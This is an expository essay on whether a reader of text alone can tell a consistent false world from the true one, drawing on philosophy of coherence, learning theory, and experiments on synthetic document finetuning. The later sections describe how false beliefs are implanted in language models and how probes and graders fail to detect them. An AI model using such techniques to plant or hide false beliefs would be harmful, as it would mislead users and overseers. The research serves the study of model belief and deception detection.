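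Russell made a similar objection in 1907 to coherence theories of truth, which define a true statement as one that coheres with some specified set of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates it with the claim that Jane Austen was hanged for murder, which coheres with some set of statements, just as the claim that she died in bed coheres with another. Coherence theorists reply that they mean coherence with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged.

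This reply may work for Austen, but it doesn't help with a mixed corpus in which half the sources describe one map and half describe its mirror image. Choosing the larger or simpler system doesn't help either, because mirror images are equally large and equally simple. Reports of what people believe can't break the tie. Ralph Walker pointed out that an arbitrary set of statements can include claims about which statements people believe, so documents about the mirror-image road could also say that every surveyor puts Arden in the south.

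Most leading coherence theorists avoid the objection that false beliefs can be as coherent as true ones by giving extra weight to beliefs close to experience, such as observations. This is reasonable for a theory about people, but for a learner with only text, a report of an observation is just another sentence, and text about a consistent false world can include such reports too.

### When agreement is evidence

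In everyday life, agreement seems to be evidence of truth. C. I. Lewis gave the classic defence of this idea in 1946. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the most likely explanation is that the story is true, because false witnesses with many stories to choose from would rarely agree, just as random errors rarely do.

Lewis thought that agreement among independent witnesses could establish the truth only if each witness had at least a little credibility alone. Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory in 1985, held that enough agreement could do so even if each report had no credibility by itself.

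Lewis was right if we define the terms in the usual way. Suppose the witnesses are conditionally independent, like Dawid and Skene's observers, who err independently given the true answer. Suppose also that a single report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Each witness must then be as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, so each report multiplies the odds by 1. Conditional independence lets us multiply the factors for separate reports, so any number of agreeing reports also leaves the odds unchanged. If each report instead multiplied the odds by 1.5, ten agreeing reports would multiply them by about 58.

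An equal mixture of the two maps meets both conditions. Whichever map is real, a document drawn at random has a 50% chance of placing Arden in the north, so even a million such documents provide no evidence for either map.

BonJour's claim can hold if we drop conditional independence. Suppose a question has n equally likely answers, and two witnesses are either both honest or both liars. Liars each pick a wrong answer at random. If the chance that the witnesses are honest is 1/n, a single report is no better than a guess. But if both give the same answer, the odds of that answer are multiplied by n − 1. For the eight compass directions, the factor is 7, so agreement raises the probability of the reported direction from one in eight to one in two.

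If only two answers are possible, the factor is 1, and agreement provides no evidence. The same is true with eight directions if the liars all pick the same wrong answer. Agreement between reports that are uninformative on their own can therefore be evidence when the liars' wrong answers vary, but not when they all describe the same false world.

Michael Huemer, who published an early argument against BonJour in 1997, later rejected both conditions in the proof. He showed that weaker versions of the conditions are consistent with BonJour's claim, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't show that the claim follows from the weaker conditions.

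### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Even if every witness has some credibility, no measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) proved this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*.

In their model, n independent sources each report a different claim. All are equally reliable, with a reliability of

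r = 1 − P(report | claim false) / P(report | claim true),

which is 0 for a worthless source and 1 for one that never reports a falsehood. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

a₀ / Σ aᵢ(1 − r)ⁱ.

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims that have the same initial probability of being entirely true.

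| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, r = 0.5 | All true after reports, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

Set A is more likely to be true if the sources' reliability is 0.5, and set B if it is 0.9. The measure of coherence doesn't depend on reliability, so it ranks the sets in the same order in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann suggest giving up the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent.

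Olsson (2005) reached a related result in *The Impossibility of Coherence* for two independent witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is fully reliable with probability r, and otherwise makes the claim with a probability equal to its initial probability, h, whether or not it is true. The reader doesn't know which kind of witness is speaking. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

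(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

If r is 0.5, two matching reports raise the probability of a surprising claim (h = 0.1) to 93% and that of a less surprising one (h = 0.3) to 89%. If r is 0.05, they raise the first to 21% and the second to 37%. A coherence measure that scores the two cases differently must therefore get the order wrong for some value of r. A measure that gives every complete agreement the same score avoids this error, but it can't help the reader compare such cases.

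Olsson objects that Bovens and Hartmann's result can be avoided in the same way, since a measure could rate their two sets as equally coherent. Whether this works depends on how one defines the link between coherence and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bovens and Hartmann require that a set at least as coherent as another be at least as likely to be true. On that definition, equally coherent sets must be equally likely to be true, so rating the two sets as equally coherent does not avoid the result.

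Agreement can still be evidence under both results. In Olsson's examples, two matching reports always raise the probability of the claim, and in computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. But the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the sources are, which a reader can't work out from the coherence of their claims. Both models also assume that each source has some credibility, which a randomly chosen document in the equal mixture lacks.

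### Could the false world be a translation?

The best reply to the proof by renaming is that its sentences describe the real world in another language. Suppose that in this language "Arden" means Eskby, "Belmar" means Dunholt, and so on. Every sentence about the mirror-image road is then true. A model trained on those sentences has learned the real road under unfamiliar names, and it is a mistake to call its answers false because they would be false in English.

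This reply is correct if we consider only the text. If nothing outside the corpus connects the names to places, no fact makes "Arden is in the south" an error rather than a difference in vocabulary. The reply also removes the contradiction from a mixed corpus, because the two halves would then describe the same road in two languages.

This argument applies only if the renaming is complete. If the program swaps "north" and "south" only in direction statements, reading "north" as "south" makes those statements true. But the same reading makes the general sentence that towns further north have higher latitudes false, so no consistent translation of this kind exists. The renaming in Krestnikov's experiment was similarly incomplete wherever a Wikipedia paragraph kept a detail of the original city, such as a river.

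The reply also needs some limit on what counts as a translation. A dictionary that swaps four names cannot turn the east–west road into the true one. But if we can give words any meaning we like, Putnam's and Newman's arguments suggest that we could make almost any consistent text true. A reasonable requirement is that a short dictionary, fixed in advance, should also translate sentences that nobody has written yet. This allows the swap of town names but rules out an interpretation put together sentence by sentence.

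Even a complete translation can mislead somebody who uses it. A traveller in Belmar who asks the way to Arden means a particular town. If the model answers "south", the traveller goes the wrong way, even if the sentence is true in another language. Whoever wrote the false documents may also have used "Arden" for the same town as everyone else and been wrong about where it is.

The same proof applies if we ask which half of the corpus uses names as the traveller does, rather than which half is true. The mixture is the same whichever half it is, so we can't answer this question from text alone either.

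### Learning meaning from true assertions

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In one thought experiment, they ask whether a system could learn to run programs by reading source code without seeing the output. One reply is that code often contains tests, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which state what a value should be. Programmers usually write tests they expect to pass, so the text contains evidence about meaning.

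Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined the limits of this evidence in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the result is always correct. It must represent each expression so that another program, without access to those results, can tell for any context where two expressions are valid whether they have the same value.

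This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property the researchers call strong transparency. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the expression, and uses that string's position as the representation. In arithmetic, "4" and "2 + 2" lead to the same position, and "5" leads to a different one.

Learning the values of expressions from text can be impossible if those values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which programs test whether a number n is less than a hidden number m, which differs between languages. In one of the languages m is infinite, so the test always succeeds. If a learner tests finitely many values of n and every test succeeds, it can't tell whether m is infinite or just larger than all the values tested. This result applies only if the learner must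 be right in every context. If n has a known upper limit, the learner can find where the test starts to fail, if it does, with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of that limit.

The researchers make no strong claim about natural language. Their learner has an advantage over the reader of a mixed corpus, because the answers it receives are never false. What it learns is also limited, since a position in a list of strings shows that "4" and "2 + 2" have the same value but not what that value is. By this standard, a learner given correct answers about the language of the mirror-image road could understand that language perfectly. The positive result therefore fits the translation reply and doesn't help the traveller in Belmar.

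### Detecting falsehoods after reading only truths

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program can learn to detect a model's false statements by reading true ones. They treat a world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a numbered list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and one of them is real. It receives only true statements, one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears.

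The detector has unlimited computing power and can check whether a statement belongs to a given world on the list and whether the model can produce it. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it always gives the right answer about whether the model can produce a falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for every possible model exactly when it is possible to identify the real world from the same data.

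If the list contains only the true road and its mirror image, identification is easy, because the first sentence on which the maps differ shows which is true. Infinite lists can make identification impossible. Suppose that in world n only statements 1 to n are true, and that in one further world all statements are true. The model under test can produce every statement. An adversary repeats statements 1 to n until the detector declares that the model produces falsehoods, which it must eventually do to be right if world n is the real one. The adversary then adds statement n + 1 and repeats the longer list. If the detector makes this declaration at every stage, every statement eventually appears. All the statements are then true, so the model never produced a falsehood, yet the detector declared infinitely often that it did.

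(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and state that detection is impossible there. This appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right world. Their theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

With labels, the detector can succeed for any list of worlds if it eventually sees every possible statement, true or false, correctly labeled. It accepts the model until it sees a statement labeled "false" that the model can produce. If the model can produce any falsehood, the detector will eventually see such a statement.

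The detector in the impossibility result never sees a falsehood, but half of the documents in the mixed road corpus describe a false map, and nothing tells the reader which half. In the general theorem, the detector gets a label for every statement, whereas the reader of the road corpus needs only one label to choose between the two maps.

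## What can expose a consistent false world

The proof by renaming applies only to a false world that is a perfect image of the true one. Invented worlds are rarely that complete, because whoever changes one fact must also find and change everything that follows from it.

### Counting what a false fact changes

The corpus about the five towns covers 20 basic facts: the direction between each of the 10 pairs of towns, five latitudes and five temperatures. A program can put Arden south of Belmar by moving it to a spot between Belmar and Corwen, which changes only three facts (the direction between Arden and Belmar, and Arden's latitude and temperature). Moving Arden to the southern end of the road changes six. Reversing the whole road changes 18, all except Corwen's latitude and temperature.

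The number of necessary changes grows with the size of the world. On a road with 50 towns, moving one town from one end to the other changes 49 directions. Documents about real towns would also mention day lengths, harvest dates and people's journeys, which would need changing too. If the program misses each necessary change with a probability of 1%, it has an 83% chance of making 18 changes without an omission, but only a 0.004% chance of making 1,000.

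When the program misses a change, a true statement remains in the false world and looks like an error. One such contradiction means little, but several can be informative because the true statements agree with one another. If ten stray sentences in a corpus about the mirror-image road all put Arden in the cold north, the reader has good evidence of a second map. The reader still has to find out which map is real, since a true corpus that includes a few documents about a false map could contain the same kind of contradictions.

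### Linked problems and added subjects

Krestnikov tested whether such links can weaken a false rule during training. In one corpus, a single false rule produced the errors, but the problems also contained checks that connected them to other areas of mathematics. The false rule from the earlier example, for instance, turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. If x is 1, the original expression equals 21 and the false result equals 11. A solution that uses this rule and then checks the result must either show the mismatch or hide it with another false rule.

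| Parameters | Pair accuracy with linked checks | Pair accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| 12 million | 64.2% | 49.6% |
| 86 million | 60.5% | 51.4% |

With the checks, models of all three sizes rated the correct solution higher more than half the time. But Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy, and the aggregate share could be much closer to 50%, especially in small models. A failed check may simply make the false solution harder to predict. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the decline with size.

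In another test, Krestnikov added correct problems from other subjects to a corpus with a false rule. When these made up 25% of the corpus, pair accuracy on differentiation rose from 35% to 56%. It fell at 50%, perhaps because the added problems diluted the original ones. This test used only the smallest models and again measured only pair accuracy. The two results make it plausible that links to other subjects help, but they don't establish how much.

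### Teaching a false fact to an existing model

Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch, so they had no prior knowledge that could contradict the corpus. A model already trained on much of the web has learned many facts that could contradict a false world. Researchers can measure how much these facts protect the model by using synthetic document finetuning, which trains an existing model on many generated documents that present a false claim as fact.

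Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, began each experiment with a detailed description of a world where the claim was true. A language model listed the kinds of document that might mention the claim, planned individual documents, then wrote and revised them. The researchers usually trained the target model on about 40,000 of these documents. Their main target was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

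The 12 false claims tested fell into three groups. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. Others concerned earlier events, such as twelve countries bidding for the 2034 football World Cup, although Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The rest were blatantly false, including claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that calculations give different results in different places.

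The trained models accepted most of the claims but not the most implausible ones. In the strictest test, the model was given descriptions of both the true and the false version and had to reason about which was more likely. Its belief in the false version fell with each less plausible group of claims. The results could also depend on the question. After training on the false inverse-cube law of gravity, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem but identified it as false when given both versions.

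A programming mistake gave some evidence that consistency matters. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. They later found that the model writing the first drafts had not received the description of the false world, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. On the strictest measure in another test, paraphrases of the description worked about as well as the same amount of text from varied documents.

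### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model only repeats an implanted claim or uses it like other knowledge. For each false claim, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Their 24 claims included a fourth group of subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. For comparison, they also tried putting the claims in the model's instructions and editing its parameters directly.

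The models trained on documents applied the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. After training on documents that said cakes bake at 450 °F, a model used that temperature in code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Most implanted beliefs survived when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Claims given only in the instructions often did not survive the same challenges, and direct editing worked poorly throughout.

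Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and found that its belief in them hardly changed with reasoning lengths of up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but its answer was still 450 °F. Blatantly false claims were the main exception, since models could often identify them as false when asked to criticise a text.

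The researchers also looked for traces of the truth inside the models by training a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applying it to the implanted claims. For all but the most blatant falsehoods, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But it did the same for models that were only given the false claim in their instructions, and those models abandoned the claim under pressure, so this kind of probe can't show that a belief is deep. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, which is a particular problem when the false world is coherent.

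A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 facts that the researchers had not implanted. They trained a probe on labelled statements about 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe recognised most of the false facts, but it missed every false event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

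Even where the probe succeeded, it may have detected a difference in style rather than disbelief. It partly detected how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A more careful generator could remove this difference.

Other researchers doubt that anyone can yet measure these beliefs well. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), checking whether an implanted belief took hold is essentially as hard as finding out what any model believes. Looking for signs of doubt in a model's written reasoning is also difficult. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes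 an automatic search of about 80,000 samples for suspicions that researchers had planted the information as a test. Even the stronger of its graders raised many false alarms, and the researchers did not check how many real cases it missed.

### Traces of an incomplete world

A model may also adopt an implanted claim without changing its belief in the claim's consequences. A smaller experiment implanted three of the blatant falsehoods in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and used probes to estimate their belief in 20 statements related to each claim. In the smaller model, belief in the related statements rose for all three claims. In the larger one, it clearly rose for only one. The false baking advice was not that claim. The larger model's belief in the advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its average belief in the consequences went from 0.47 to 0.45. A model with such inconsistent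 beliefs could reveal the false claim when questioned about the consequences. However, the 70-billion-parameter model did apply its false claims elsewhere, and the smaller experiment tested few statements.

Training on false documents can also make a model worse at telling what is real from what is not. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described an AI system with an unusual behaviour, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, although the documents were unrelated to Harry Potter.

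Reality drift depends strongly on when the training happens. Developers first train a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Wang, Slocum and their colleagues trained finished assistants. Nutter and colleagues instead computed the change on the model from before post-training and added it to the finished assistant, a method they call grafting. They compared the two methods on five false facts, at a point where both had produced about the same level of belief.

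| Model | Belief in the false facts | Gap in belief between real and made-up things | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false documents | 10 | 87 | 79 |
| Trained as a finished assistant | 84 | 60 | 66 |
| Grafted | 82 | 81 | 78 |

In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on their animal welfare documents before post-training, then did a smaller version of the post-training themselves. The model's belief in unrelated made-up claims ended only five points above a comparison model's. An outsider might therefore be able to use drift to detect a false world added late, but one added early may cause almost no drift. Starting each document with a marker, as Slocum and colleagues did, also reduces drift.

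A model's earlier knowledge works best against false claims that conflict with much of what it has read, such as a new law of gravity. It offers little protection against a false report of an isolated event that could easily have happened. This knowledge also comes from text, so if the original training data had described the false world, the model would resist later corrections in the same way.

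### When the simpler world is the true one

When two worlds fit the text equally well, a reader may prefer the one with the shorter description. Description length had no clear effect of its own in Krestnikov's training experiments, but a reader can still use it to choose. One standard way to make this rule exact is to assign a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ to a world whose description takes L bits, so each extra bit halves that world's prior odds.

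This rule favours the truth when a few laws produce the real facts and the false world breaks one of them. On the true road, a single law gives every town's temperature from its latitude. Suppose a false corpus changes only Arden's temperature. Its description needs the same law plus an exception that names one of five towns and, say, one of 16 temperatures. Specifying one of these 80 possible exceptions takes 6.3 bits, so the reader's odds are 80 to 1 in favour of the true road.

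The description of a false law gets even longer when it includes the law's wider consequences. Slocum and colleagues ask what an inverse cube law of gravity would do to the length of a year. The false world needs new calendars and a new history of astronomy if the year changes, or another mechanism if the year stays the same. A false rule can therefore be as short as the true one and still require a longer description of the world. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c is no longer than the correct one, but every check that fails needs an explanation.

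A simple falsehood has an advantage over an irregular truth. Suppose Corwen stands on a hill and has an average temperature of 7 °C, not the 10 °C that its latitude suggests. The true description has to include this exception, so the odds are 80 to 1 in favour of a false corpus that gives 10 °C. The mistake is easy to make, because a program that fills gaps in its knowledge with a general rule will produce it. The reader would need fairly strong evidence to overcome these odds. A thermometer reading that is 1,000 times as likely in the true world would change them to 12.5 to 1 in favour of the truth.

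For many historical facts, simplicity does not help distinguish true claims from false ones. One false claim used by Slocum and colleagues was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf, a breakaway tour. A world where he accepted takes about as long to describe as one where he refused.

### Evidence from outside the text

A calculation can settle some claims. Putting x = 1 into 3(2x + 5) shows that the false rule gives the wrong number, and Krestnikov used a computer algebra program to check models' answers. The computer has to carry out the calculation, because a language model that predicts what result a text would give may reproduce the false rule.

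Somebody has to make an observation to tell the true map of the road from its mirror image. A thermometer in Arden would show about 8 °C under the true map and 12 °C under the mirror image. The observation also connects a name to a place, which the text couldn't do, because the person with the thermometer has to go to the town that the traveller means by "Arden".

Forecasts can also expose a consistent false world over time. Suppose the more northerly of Arden and Eskby is the colder town on 80% of days. The true map, which puts Arden further north, gives an 80% chance that Arden will be colder tomorrow, while the mirror image gives 20%. Each day's temperatures multiply the odds by 4 in favour of one map or the other. Starting from even odds, if Arden is colder on four of the next five days, the odds become 64 to 1 for the true map. Nobody could have written the documents to fit weather that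 had not happened yet, but the reader still needs an honest report of the temperatures.

### How many trusted answers it takes

The easiest outside evidence to get is often a few questions with answers known to be correct. A set of n yes-or-no answers has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ worlds. Choosing among k equally consistent worlds therefore takes at least log₂ k answers, rounded up, in the worst case. That many are enough if each question divides the remaining worlds as evenly as possible.

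| Consistent worlds | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 120 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 20 |

The five towns can be ordered in 120 ways. Without any text, a reader needs seven well-chosen questions of the form "Is Arden north of Belmar?" to find the right order. After reading the mixed corpus, the reader needs only one, so the text supplies 5.9 of the 6.9 bits needed.

The questions have to be ones on which the worlds disagree. Asking for Corwen's latitude is useless, because both maps put it at 52 degrees. If each question can rule out only one of 1,000 worlds, finding the true one may take 999 answers. But if the worlds disagree at random on half of all questions, then after 17 randomly chosen questions, the chance that any of the 999 false worlds still fits the answers is below 1%.

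The count also assumes that the answers are always right and that the true world is one of the k. If the answers are right 90% of the time, each provides at most 0.53 bits, so choosing reliably among 1,000 worlds takes at least about 19 answers. If the true world isn't one of the k, a false world may happen to fit the answers, so it makes sense to hold back some questions and test the remaining world on them. Semi-verified learning uses trusted data in much the same way to choose from its short list.

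Links between facts reduce the number of yes-or-no answers a reader needs. If a program could reverse the road's directions, latitudes and temperatures separately, there would be eight possible maps, and the reader would need three answers to choose among them. The general sentences about latitude and cold rule out six of these maps, so one answer is enough to choose between the remaining two. If a corpus instead reports 20 unrelated events, any of which could be false, there are 2²⁰ possible worlds, or about a million, and the reader needs 20 answers, one for each event.

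Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' strict probe had labels for 59 other subjects, but these were not enough to expose a plausible false event about the sixtieth. Checking the rest of the corpus helps expose such an event only if something connects the two, such as a source that is often wrong.
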